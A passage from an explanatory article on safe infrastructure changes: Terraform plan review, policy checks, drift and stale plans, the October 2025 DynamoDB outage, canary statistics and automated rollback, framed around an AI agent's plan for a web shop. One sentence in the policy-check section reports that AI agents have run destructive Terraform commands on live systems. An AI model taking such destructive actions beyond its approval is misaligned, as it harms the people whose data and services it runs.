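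### From a text file to a running server

Terraform works with three versions of the infrastructure. The configuration files describe what the engineers want. The state file records what Terraform found or built the last time it ran. The third is the real infrastructure. It has no central list, so Terraform has to query the cloud provider about each resource separately.

Suppose an engineer at the web shop wants to carry out the first step of the AI agent's plan and move to smaller servers.

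1. The engineer changes the machine type in the configuration file.
2. The "plan" command asks the provider for the current settings of every resource in the state file and updates the record. Engineers call this a refresh.
3. Terraform compares the refreshed record with the configuration and computes the actions that would remove the differences.
4. Terraform saves the plan to a file, along with the configuration, the tool versions and a copy of the state it started from.
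5. A colleague or a program reads the plan and approves or rejects it.
6. The "apply" command carries out the actions in the saved file.

Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation when it applies a saved plan, because someone should already have approved the plan. HashiCorp promises that Terraform will make only the changes in the plan, even if another machine applies it days later.

That promise covers only saved plans. Many teams attach a preview to the code review, then generate a new plan after the reviewer approves the edit. HashiCorp calls the preview a speculative plan and warns that other people's changes in the meantime can make the final plan different, so engineers should always check the final plan, which nobody has read yet.

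### The line a reviewer must notice

Now suppose an engineer sees that the shop's database is unencrypted and changes one word in the file, from "false" to "true". A reviewer who reads only the edit sees a sensible security improvement. But AWS can encrypt a database like this one only when it creates it, so the plan, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```
  # aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
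-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
      ~ id                = "db-7F3K" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The important line ends in "forces replacement". The symbol "-/+" means that Terraform will destroy the resource and then create a new one, so the shop would get an empty encrypted database and, without a backup, lose its existing orders.

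The wording of a Terraform plan doesn't help the reviewer judge how serious a replacement is. In HashiCorp's tutorial, a changed password forces Terraform to replace a randomly generated pet name, and the output has the same "must be replaced" and "1 to destroy" as it would for a resource that holds the company's records. Reviewers have to know for themselves how important each resource is.

Renaming the database's entry in the file looks even more harmless. SadServers, a site for practising server repairs, explains that Terraform will plan to destroy the resource with the old name and create one with the new name, unless the engineer adds a note that the entry has moved. This time the plan lists the destruction and the creation separately, and in a long plan they may be far apart.

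### Automatic checks on the plan

Terraform can also write the plan in JSON, which other programs can read. The encryption edit would appear there as the actions "delete" and "create", with a code meaning that Terraform cannot update the resource in place. A policy check is a program that tests the plan against written rules, such as "reject any plan that deletes a database". HashiCorp's tool for this is Sentinel. The check applies its rules to every plan, including the hundredth of the week, which a reviewer may only skim. This matters more when an AI agent is running the commands, since agents have already run destructive Terraform commands on live systems.

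Engineers can also protect a single resource with the "prevent_destroy" setting, which makes any plan that would destroy that resource fail. Agent Zone, an anonymous reference site, shows this for a database. But the setting is part of the resource's entry, so it disappears if someone deletes or renames that entry.

Most ready-made rules are about security. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) ran such rules on 812 Terraform projects from GitHub. AWS projects passed 76.5% of the checks, Google Cloud projects 64% and Azure projects 58.6%. On average, each project failed about 30 checks. Many public projects are probably samples or exercises, so a company's own files may do better. Still, a team that made every rule compulsory at once could expect a long list of failures, and a long list tempts people to waive rules without reading them.

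A policy check also works only if the plan contains the value it tests. The plan lists some values, such as the address of a server that hasn't been created yet, as "known after apply", so a rule that depends on such a value can't be tested beforehand.

Unknown values can also make a plan list updates that never happen. If the configuration looks up information that depends on a resource about to change, Terraform has to wait until the apply to read it. Until then, it marks everything that uses the information as a possible update. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* explains that if the information has not changed, Terraform makes none of these updates. Reviewers who often see such false updates will probably read later plans less carefully.

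### A correct calculation from a wrong picture

The refresh can also go wrong. An exercise in HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state* has the reader set the wrong geographical region. Terraform looks for the server there, doesn't find it, and reports it as deleted. Missing permissions can have a similar effect. According to HashiCorp, some providers return a "not found" error when access is denied, and Terraform then plans to create a resource that already exists.

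The plan also leaves out anything that Terraform doesn't manage. If a colleague created a server by hand, a plan to close a firewall port won't show that the server needs that port open.

AI agents that inspect infrastructure have the same weakness. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) made one diagnostic tool silently return nothing. An agent's success rate at detecting faults fell from 50% to 40%, and at locating them from 22.2% to 11.1%. Their own system, which must check each fact with two different tools before drawing a conclusion, averaged 50% with a faulty tool, against 27.3% for the ordinary agent. They tested only one model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to others.

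### Plans that pass the preview and fail on deployment

Cloud providers enforce many rules that Terraform doesn't check. For example, Azure requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region. Terraform accepts a file that puts them in different regions, and the error appears only when Azure rejects the request.

Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, built a tool called Zodiac to find such rules. It searched Terraform projects on GitHub for regularities that might be rules. For each one, it deployed two nearly identical configurations, one that followed the possible rule and one that broke it, and accepted the rule if only the first deployed. After removing 29 false ones, the researchers had 510 rules covering 52 types of Azure resource.

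They also recorded when the rule-breaking configurations failed.

| Point of failure | Share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| Terraform's Azure plug-in objects before sending a request | 9.00% |
| Terraform finds that the resource already exists | 5.84% |
| Azure rejects the request to create the resource | 74.94% |
| Azure accepts the request but fails while building | 7.79% |
| Everything seems to work, but the result is wrong | 2.43% |

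All of these failures happened after Terraform had compiled the files, so even the plug-in's errors appeared during deployment. The last row is small but worrying because those failures produced no error message. Typically, one new resource had overridden another.

Terraform's "validate" command checks the files without contacting the provider. Zodiac deliberately broke a rule in each of about 500 test cases. The command reported a problem in 11.74% of them, and only about 4% of all the cases produced an error about the provider's rules. Because the violations were deliberate, these figures measure how few of them the command detects, not how often engineers make such mistakes.

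The researchers ran Zodiac's rules over the roughly 4,200 projects they had used for testing and found violations in 85, or 2.0%. The true rate for first drafts is probably higher, since people tend to publish files that have worked, and Zodiac doesn't cover every rule. Experts make these mistakes too. Four examples in the official documentation for Terraform's Azure plug-in could not be deployed. One broke two rules, and the obvious fix for the first would have broken a third.

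*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) notes that most earlier systems for generating configurations with AI checked only the text of the file. A file that refers to an outdated machine image passes such a check but fails when AWS tries to start the machine. The paper's system therefore deploys each configuration and returns any error to the model for another attempt. This raised the rate of successful deployment, but the configurations matched the user's intent and met security requirements far less often than they deployed successfully, according to *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026).

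*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) examined why model-written files fail the "validate" command. The failures from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 were mostly references to undeclared resources. GPT-5.4 also wrote loops in which two resources each needed the other to exist first. These errors do little harm, because Terraform catches them before it changes anything. But they were common in complex configurations with encryption and network logging, and a file that fails can't get a security score, so the scores leave out many of the configurations where security matters most.

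The preview catches files that make no sense, and the provider rejects requests that break its rules. Neither catches a valid plan that does the wrong thing, such as the encryption edit, which would have deployed without an error.

### Drift, and the check for stale plans

Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider and found that engineers often cause drift for good reasons. During an outage, for instance, changing a setting in the provider's web console is quicker than editing a file and waiting for a plan.

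Suppose the web shop's on-call engineer doubles the size of the database by hand during the December sales and nobody updates the file. The next plan will include an action to return it to its original size, even if the plan's author only wanted to rename a server. The reviewer will see a normal update from a large machine to a small one, with nothing to explain why it was large.

Yang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the provider's logs and updates the Terraform files to match changes like this one. It got 80% of 372 test cases right on the first attempt, compared with 49% for a general-purpose Claude agent. About one update in five was still wrong, so its updates need review before they are accepted.

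Drift that happens after approval is more dangerous, because no reviewer will see it. Terraform partly guards against this by giving each version of the state record a serial number and saving the starting version's number in the plan. If the state's number has changed by the time someone applies the plan, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. A respondent on HashiCorp's forum explains the mechanism in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*.

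This check can be too strict. A housekeeping change to the record makes a plan stale even if the infrastructure is the same, as described in another thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*. The check can also be too lax, which is worse. It compares one record with another, not with the real system, so if someone edits a server by hand between the plan and the apply, the serial number stays the same and the old plan still counts as fresh.

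The check once had a gap. Terraform numbered the first record differently depending on where a team stored it, so under certain conditions an old plan could overwrite a newer record without any error. The programmer yardbirdsax (2023) described the problem and supplied a fix in *make remote state initial behavior the same as local state*, and HashiCorp adopted it.

This gives teams a reason to approve saved plans quickly. If a board takes two weeks, the infrastructure may change before the plan is applied.

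### When the apply stops halfway

An apply can fail partway through, for instance because a data centre has run out of machines of the right size. Terraform then stops, keeps the resources it has already created and does not start on the rest, according to Encore's *When Terraform Apply Fails Halfway Through* (2026). Encore sells a competing product, but HashiCorp's own advice is consistent with this. The completed actions have changed Terraform's record of the infrastructure, so the saved plan is stale and the engineer needs a new plan and, in a strict team, a new approval.

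Terraform has no command that undoes an apply. HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* recommends restoring the old configuration, then making, reviewing and applying a new plan. A rollback is therefore a new change with the same risks as any other. If the web shop rolled back the encryption edit this way, Terraform would destroy the empty encrypted database and create an empty unencrypted one.

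Fixing a failed deployment can also affect resources that had no faults. Qiu and colleagues estimate that breaking one of their rules could, in the worst case, force an engineer to recreate about seven types of resource on average, and would block about six more until the fix. In one example, two networks have overlapping addresses, which causes a problem only when Terraform tries to connect them. Azure doesn't allow most direct changes to a network's addresses, so the engineer may have to rebuild the networks and everything inside them.

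Even a report of success needs checking. *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug*, from HashiCorp's current owner IBM, describes a fault in Terraform 1.1.0 and 1.1.1 that caused some applies to report success without making any of the planned changes. Those applies also emptied the state file, which left Terraform without a record of the infrastructure.

### AWS, October 2025: an old plan over a new one

The worst recent case of a stale plan was the Amazon DynamoDB service disruption, which did not involve Terraform. This account comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and all times are Pacific.

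DynamoDB is a database service that AWS's customers and many of its own services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the network addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS updates them automatically and splits the work between two kinds of program. The Planner watches the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines to use and how much traffic each should get. Three Enactors, each in a different Availability Zone, pick up the plans and apply them to one name after another. The Enactors work independently so that updates continue if one fails.

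Before it started on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. Enactors normally finished quickly, so one check was enough. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow and had to keep retrying. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every address. Then three things happened in quick succession:

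1. The second Enactor finished and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
2. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
3. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and so removed every machine from the main address.

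From 11:48 p.m. nobody could make a new connection to DynamoDB through that address. Deleting the live plan had also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

In the lecture *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, Gupta (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, blames the assumption that a program will run fast enough. The clean-up similarly assumed that a very old plan could not be in use. By AWS's description, both programs judged plans by their age, and neither checked which plan was live when it acted.

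AWS mentions no new release or mistaken command. The fault was a latent defect triggered by a delay. Yet every DNS plan is a change, and the only gate AWS describes for these plans is the freshness check. The old plan correctly passed that check, but the result then became outdated.

Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records at 2:25 a.m. The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. because other services had fallen behind. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, keeps a lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases expired during the outage, and EC2 then tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that manage the leases, which restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

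New servers could now start, but a backlog of network settings left many without a working connection. The service that spreads traffic across servers tested some of them too early. It repeatedly removed healthy servers and put them back, until engineers disabled part of the automation at 9:36 a.m. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

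### An approval holds only for the state that was checked

Terraform reduces the risk of a race like this one by locking the state record while it works, so a second run has to wait. HashiCorp warns that turning the lock off is dangerous if others may be working on the same infrastructure. AWS wanted its Enactors to work independently, and a lock on the whole plan would have made them wait for one another. If each update had instead been allowed to go through only if the live plan was older, the slow Enactor's update would have failed and the newer plan would have stayed in place.

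The same applies when the check is a person's approval. Suppose the web shop's owner approves the agent's plan to delete a list of unused storage volumes on Friday. On Monday a colleague copies the only backup of the order records onto one of them, then disconnects it. The agent deletes the volumes on Tuesday. The owner's decision was right on Friday, and Terraform's check for stale plans would not catch the problem, because nobody has changed the state record.

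To prevent this, the system can record the facts behind the approval, for example that no server uses the volume and that nobody has written to it since March. The executor can then check those facts immediately before each deletion, as some execution systems built for AI agents now do, and go back to the owner only if one of them has changed. This is better than asking the owner again before every deletion, which would also prevent the mistake but would soon become a formality. Checking only whether a server uses the volume would not have been enough here, because the colleague had already disconnected it, but checking the date of the last write would have saved the backup.

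## Canary releases: judging a change on a small share of traffic

A canary release tests how a service behaves after a change by comparing the few servers or users that have the change with others that don't. A Terraform plan lists what the tool will do, but not how the service will behave afterwards. Canary releases are named after the canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds sooner than it affected people.

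AWS's pipeline, which deploys a change to one machine and then to waves of Regions, is a good model for the whole process. The web shop can copy its first stages. Suppose the shop has ten servers, each handling ten requests a second, and the owner wants to try the first step of the AI agent's plan, moving to smaller machines.

### Choosing the two groups

Like AWS, the shop starts with one server, which puts 10% of its requests at risk. Large services can start with a much smaller share. Klein and colleagues describe canaries at Google that received 1% or 0.1% of traffic. A smaller share limits the damage, but collecting enough evidence takes longer.

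Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, part of the guide to an open-source release tool that Netflix and Google built, recommends comparing the canary with a separate baseline instead of the servers already running. The baseline is a new group that runs the old version, starts at the same time as the canary, and has the same size and traffic. A server that has just started often answers slowly because it hasn't yet stored recent answers in memory. If the shop compared its new small server with the nine old ones, which had been running for weeks, it might blame the machine size for the slow start. So it replaces a second server with a new machine of the old size and compares the small server with that one, while the other eight keep running.

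A baseline doesn't remove every difference. If each group has only one server, either could be on an overloaded part of the network, and larger groups make such accidents matter less. Comparing the same servers before and after the change is riskier still, because Google counts time as one of the biggest sources of variation in measurements. Comparing a Monday canary with Sunday's shoppers would mostly measure the difference between the two days. For software on people's own televisions and phones, the groups consist of users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix assigns users to the two groups at random.

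### Choosing the measurements

The shop would measure the share of requests that fail and how long the server takes to answer, because customers notice both. Processor use would be a poor choice, since a smaller machine will be busier even if no customer is worse off. Google warns that noisy measurements like this can lead operators to ignore the canary or switch it off.

The shop also has to record measurements separately for each group. Google's faulty version, released to 5% of traffic, raised the overall error rate to only 1%, which may look like an ordinary bad hour. And if the canary lasts 30 minutes but the monitoring system reports errors over the past hour, errors from before the release will count against the new version.

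Each added measurement raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop watched 20 unrelated measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change would have a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measurements. Davidovič and Beyer (2018) report in *Canary Analysis Service* that a few good measurements usually work much better than many, and that good ones are surprisingly rare. A good measurement should stay steady while the service is healthy and change sharply when it isn't.

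### How many requests are enough

Suppose 0.1% of the shop's requests normally fail, and the owner wants to know if the smaller machine doubles that to 0.2%. The owner accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of requests needed in each group:

```
(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 18,500
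```

The first bracket combines the values for the two probabilities the owner chose, 1.645 for the 5% and 0.842 for the 80%. The second bracket reflects how much error counts vary by chance. The last term is the size of the rise, squared, so smaller rises take much more traffic to detect.

With 18,500 requests, the baseline would have about 18 errors and the canary about 37. The shop would learn of the problem in half an hour, after about 18 extra failed requests. The table applies the same method to other rises in the error rate, except in its last row, which shows how many requests the canary must handle to have a 95% chance of meeting a rare fault at least once.

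| What the canary should reveal | Requests needed | Time at ten requests a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors rise from 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,300 in each group | 4 minutes |
| Errors rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 18,500 in each group | 31 minutes |
| Errors rise from 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.3 million in each group | 36 hours |
| A fault strikes one request in a million | 3 million in the canary | 3.5 days |

The figures assume that requests fail independently. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when one customer keeps reloading a broken page, so operators usually need more requests than this.

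The last row is optimistic for another reason. Three million requests would produce about 3,000 ordinary failures and, on average, three from the rare fault. Those three would stand out only if the monitoring system sorted errors by type and this type was new.

Operators therefore look for different problems at different stages. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a small canary can detect a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, but subtler comparisons require 10% or 50% of users to have the change. Google likewise suggests judging the smallest stage only by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests.

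### Waves and bake time

At the shop's rate, the one-hour wait that AWS typically requires after a one-box stage would cover 36,000 requests. This is about twice what the shop needs to catch a doubling of errors, but it gives only a 3.5% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million fault even once. AWS pipelines also wait for a minimum number of requests, which can be low. Graphite, a company that makes code review tools, quotes Amazon's example of at least 100 requests to one function of a service. A hundred requests have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 3% of them, so a minimum like this mainly shows that the new code runs at all.

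A busy Region handles a million requests in minutes, yet AWS waits twelve hours after the first regional wave. Some faults depend more on time than on the number of requests. A program that slowly uses up memory may run well all morning and crash in the evening. Other faults appear only under heavy load, which Google says is typical of performance faults. If the shop tried its smaller machine on a quiet Tuesday night, it would learn very little about how the machine would handle a Saturday afternoon.

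Bake time also has to fit the pace of releases. A team that releases every day can't bake each version for a week unless it runs several canaries at once, and Google strongly advises against that because their effects get mixed up. AWS lets releases overlap, but they are usually changing different places at any given time. For example, a morning release may be in a large late wave when an afternoon release enters the first wave.

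### Software that gives the verdict

Few operators could read these comparisons by hand for every release. In April 2018 Google and Netflix released Kayenta, a free program that compares a canary with its baseline and decides whether the canary is good enough (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, describe it as a development of Netflix's internal system. One of its tests, the Mann-Whitney U test, ranks the measurements from both groups together and checks whether the canary's tend to be higher or lower. The operator can also mark a measurement as critical, so that the whole canary fails if that measurement fails.

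The evidence on Kayenta is about its use, so its accuracy is hard to judge. Waze, the navigation app, releases software with Spinnaker and estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). If changes trigger the same share of incidents at Waze as at Google (68%), canary releases could prevent a little over a third of Waze's change-triggered incidents. Pinterest (2019) planned for two or three engineers to adopt Kayenta in six months, but it took about a year.

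Google's Canary Analysis Service was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day when Davidovič and Beyer described it. It needs at least five minutes of data and returns only "pass" or "fail". One failed check fails the whole canary. Its designers deliberately left out a confidence score so that tools that call the service wouldn't need their own rules for interpreting one.

The service also learns what is normal for each program, so if an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually treats the bad behaviour as normal and stops flagging it. An AI agent that retried automatically could cause this much faster than a person would.

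Google's team struggled to measure the service's value and, like the CAPA researchers, ruled out an experiment because outages vary too much in size. Davidovič and Beyer say the service has likely prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a post-mortem. They add that groups at Google that don't use it write noticeably more post-mortems, although those groups may differ in other ways.

Microsoft published firmer numbers for Gandalf, which monitors rollouts in Azure. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, explain that Azure was starting more than 300 rollouts a day, so several could be under way on the same machines when a fault appeared. Gandalf therefore has to work out which rollout to blame, and it does this without a matched baseline:

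1. It sorts error messages into types and looks for types that have become much more frequent than the past 30 days would predict.
2. For each rollout, it counts the faults of that type that came after the rollout on the same machine and subtracts those that came before. Faults that follow quickly count for more.
3. It drops a rollout from suspicion unless it can account for about 80% of the machines with the fault.
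4. A program trained on past cases decides whether the damage is wide enough to stop the rollout.

Gandalf's fast analysis covers the hour before and after each installation and produces a decision in about five minutes. Its slower analysis covers 30 days and takes about three hours. In one case, machines crashed one to three days after an update because the update had missed one hardware model, and Gandalf still traced the crashes to the right rollout.

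In results from 2018, Li and colleagues report that Gandalf had 92.4% precision (the share of its alarms that were right) and 100% recall (the share of bad rollouts it caught) for software on the machines that host customers' virtual servers. The recall figure means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may have got through. They also report that, of the bad rollouts Gandalf caught, it stopped 99.2% before production.

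For the services that manage Azure's infrastructure, Gandalf judged more than 1,200 regional rollouts and raised 39 alarms, stopping about 3% of the rollouts. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real faults. Precision was 37 out of 39, or 94.9%, as the paper reports. Recall was also 37 out of 39, but the paper gives 99.8%. That figure looks like the share of Gandalf's approvals that were correct, which would be high for almost any judge because most rollouts are harmless. Approving every rollout would have been correct about 97% of the time.

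Gandalf also depends on engineers, who can give more weight to an error that nearly always means a bug and less to one that is usually noise. Removing these adjustments for new types of error reduced recall by 73.2%. Gandalf missed two faults, one because of incomplete logs and the other because of a vague timeout message.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had difficulty measuring recall when it built its own judge. The first version applied simple rules to data from the hour after each release, and staff checked the results by hand. These checks gave an estimate of precision but not of recall.

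### Looking early without raising false alarms

The stated false-alarm rate of Kayenta's tests, like the 5% in the shop's calculation, holds only if the engineer checks the results once, at a time chosen in advance. But an engineer who thinks a canary is failing doesn't want to wait for all 18,500 requests, and Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers ran the tests repeatedly, hoping to catch problems early.

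Even if the change is harmless, the canary's error rate drifts above and below the baseline's by chance. An engineer who checks every minute and stops at the first bad result is therefore more likely to get a false alarm than one who checks once. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, says that repeated checking pushes the false-alarm rate of a 5% test towards 30%. At 30%, a team with ten harmless releases a week would get about three false alarms a week, instead of one every two weeks.

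Sequential tests solve this by using a wider margin of error, one that holds at every moment of the canary at once. Suppose each group has started 10,000 films, and the engineers compare the share that began playing within one second. They also compare the share within two seconds, and so on for every possible delay. The margins for one group, with *n* observations and an error allowance of *a*, are:

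```
One look:    √( ln(2/a) ÷ 2n )
Every look:  0.85 × √( (ln ln(e × n) + 0.8 × ln(1612/a)) ÷ n )
```

With 99% confidence for the two groups together, *a* is 0.005, and the margin is 1.7 percentage points for one look and 3.0 points for unlimited looks. The sequential test raises an alarm as soon as the two groups' ranges stop overlapping at any delay. It needs about three times as many observations as a single look to reach the same margin, but this hardly matters for a severe fault because the ranges separate almost immediately.

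A test that can only raise alarms would usually run forever on a harmless change. Lindon and colleagues therefore added a second rule, which ends the canary once the data rule out any difference larger than a limit the developer has set. If the developer accepts differences under five percentage points, the rule ends the test after at most about 58,000 observations in each group.

Netflix also compares the full distribution of delays instead of the average, because two versions can have the same average even though one makes a few viewers wait far longer. Netflix cares most about those viewers, who often have slow connections already and are more likely to cancel.

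In one release at Netflix, the new test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to catch a bug that stopped some devices from playing anything. Netflix's existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The researchers chose to present these two successes and gave no count of misses. Netflix also has an enormous number of viewers, so the web shop would wait longer for the same amount of evidence.

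The method works less well for rare events. For counts, such as films started, it assumes that the average rate of events stays constant during the canary. That is reasonable over a minute but doubtful over the whole evening needed to collect enough data from a rarely used device. Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* develops sequential tests for counts whose rate changes over time. Companies whose data arrive once a day can use simpler methods. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* describes one that divides the permitted false-alarm rate among a series of checks.

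### What a canary needs in order to work

A canary release requires that the operator can apply the change to only part of the service. The shop's ten servers all use one database, so a new database layout would reach every customer at once. Sometimes the operator could try a change on part of the service first but doesn't. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a change to YouTube's caching settings that engineers were fairly sure was harmless. They released it everywhere, and it disabled YouTube for 13 minutes.

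The canary also needs enough traffic of the right kind. A business that receives one request a minute would need nearly 26 days to detect a doubling of the error rate from 0.1%, even if it split all its requests between the canary and the baseline. Artificial requests can sometimes make up the shortfall, but Google points out that on a billing system they might charge real customers. Operators can also send the new version a copy of the live traffic and discard its responses. This keeps its mistakes from reaching customers but can still disturb any data the two versions share.

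A canary can catch a fault only if the damage appears in the measurements before the bake time ends. For work that comes in long jobs, Google advises that the canary last at least one whole job, so a canary of the shop's monthly invoice run would have to include a full run. Even a long bake time will miss some faults, because their trigger comes after it ends.

The comparison also works only if the damage stays in the canary group. Suppose the shop tries its shorter database timeout on one server. That server gives up on slow requests and sends them again, which overloads the database that all ten servers share. Both groups slow down together, so the comparison shows no difference and the canary passes. Google therefore also recommends fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service.

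People have to accept the result of a canary. Davidovič and Beyer mention incidents in which people ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. At Azure, Gandalf stopped an update, but the team insisted that the faults it had found were unrelated, and the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found that the update was to blame.

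Finally, a failed canary limits the harm only if the operator can undo the change. The third step of the agent's plan, deleting storage volumes that look unused, fails both this condition and the one about measurements. If the shop deleted one volume first and waited a day, its error rate wouldn't change, because no server was using the volume. If somebody needed the data a month later, it would be gone.

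## Automated rollback and changes that cannot be undone

Automated rollback, the last of the four gates, can start within minutes at any hour because nobody has to make a decision first. It works only if the operator has kept everything the previous version needs, and some changes leave no earlier state to restore.

### From an alarm to the old version

AWS's *Automate rollbacks for Amazon ECS rolling deployments with CloudWatch alarms* includes a timed demonstration on ECS, an AWS service that runs customers' programs. The test program normally answered in about 0.05 seconds. AWS set an alarm to go off if the response time exceeded 0.1 seconds at least five times in ten minutes, then released a deliberately slowed version.

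1. At 23:00:40 ECS began replacing copies of the old version with copies of the new one.
2. By 23:02:20 only the new version was running. ECS kept a record of the old one and went on watching the alarm.
3. The alarm went off, and at 23:08:22 ECS marked the release as failed and began restarting the old version.

If the alarm had not gone off before the bake time ended, ECS would have deleted its record of the old deployment, and a later alarm would have had no effect. Faults that take longer to appear need another remedy. In the Microsoft outage of November 2026, for example, the normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a fault that dated from July, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

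The operator also has to keep an exact copy of the old version. AWS stores each version as a package that nobody can alter, with a checksum that would reveal any damage. Someone must also have set up the alarm. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*, written for its machine-learning service, warns that automatic rollback does not work without one.

A change to one service can also break another, so AWS pipelines monitor a combined alarm for all of a team's services. If any of them has a problem in a Region, the pipeline reverses every release the team has in progress there. Some of those releases will be harmless, but the team doesn't have to work out which one caused the problem while customers wait.

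Reversing a change can be much faster than releasing it. Some AWS teams release to 5% of their machines at a time but roll back 33% at a time. In a blue-green deployment, the operator keeps the old version running on a complete second set of machines. Rolling back then means sending traffic back to the old set, which is almost instant, but AWS notes that the operator pays for twice the infrastructure while both sets exist.

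Even so, AWS avoids starting releases at night or at weekends, because someone may have to finish the recovery by hand after an automatic rollback. Rollbacks that nobody uses may also stop working without anyone noticing. Hilton advises a team that hasn't rolled back for a few weeks to do so anyway, while the current version is healthy and the team can return to it.

### How much harm a rollback prevents

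A simple formula estimates the damage from a faulty release:

```
requests harmed = exposed share × request rate × added failure probability
                  × (detection time + reversal time)
```

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them to a new version, which fails half of the requests it gets. Detecting the fault takes five minutes and rolling back takes two, or 420 seconds in total. In that time, 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 420 = 2,100 requests fail. If the operator had released the new version to everyone, 210,000 would have failed.

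Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, points out that releasing in steps doesn't make a fault less likely, so its whole benefit comes from reducing the exposed share. Automated rollback shortens the time a faulty version runs, but it can't make up for a large exposed share. In the ECS demonstration, the new version had been serving everyone for about six minutes when the rollback began. On the service in the formula, if half of the requests had failed, that would have been about 180,000 failed requests in that time.

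A small canary takes longer to reveal a subtle fault, but the delay harms few requests. In the web shop's canary, a doubling of errors harmed only about 18 requests before the fault was detected. Releasing the same fault to all users of this larger service would harm 86,400 requests if nobody noticed for a day.

Rolling back a change can take far longer than two minutes. During an outage of Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering web traffic, engineers began restoring the "last known good" configuration at 17:40 UTC. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, they restored it in phases and recovered some machines by hand, and the outage ended at 00:05, more than six hours later.

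Instead of rolling back, engineers can release a corrected version, which they call rolling forward. This adds the time needed to write and test the correction, and Hilton says Google has often seen hurried fixes fail or make things worse.

The formula holds only if the harm stops when the old version is restored. This is not true of changes that alter stored data, start an overload, or act on the outside world.

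### Data the old version cannot read

According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common reason that Amazon could not roll back a release was a change to a protocol, the way programs write data or communicate with one another. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves and the operator restores the old version an hour later, the old version can't read any file saved in that hour.

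Amazon avoids this by splitting the change into two releases. In its example, the owners of a service that stores data as XML want to move to JSON.

| Version | Reads | Writes | Can the operator return to the version before? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Original | XML | XML | |
| 2. Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | Yes, because no JSON exists yet |
| 3. Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | Yes, because version 2 reads both |

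Each step is safe to undo on its own, but the operator can't undo both, because version 1 can't read the JSON already written. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days between the two releases. It also checks that every server has received version 2, since many release tools report success once a minimum number of servers have the change. Any server that missed it would fail as soon as the others began writing JSON. The service can stop reading XML only after a program has rewritten all the old data.

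Hilton describes the same approach for databases. If the web shop wants to add a column to its orders table, it first releases a version that adds no features but works with both the old and new layouts. It then changes the table and releases the version that uses the column. If either release goes wrong, the shop can restore the previous version without changing the table.

These faults can be hard to see in a code review. In another of Amazon's examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if a signal doesn't arrive. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds by editing one number. During the rollout, servers running the old version treat their updated partners as failed and close the connections.

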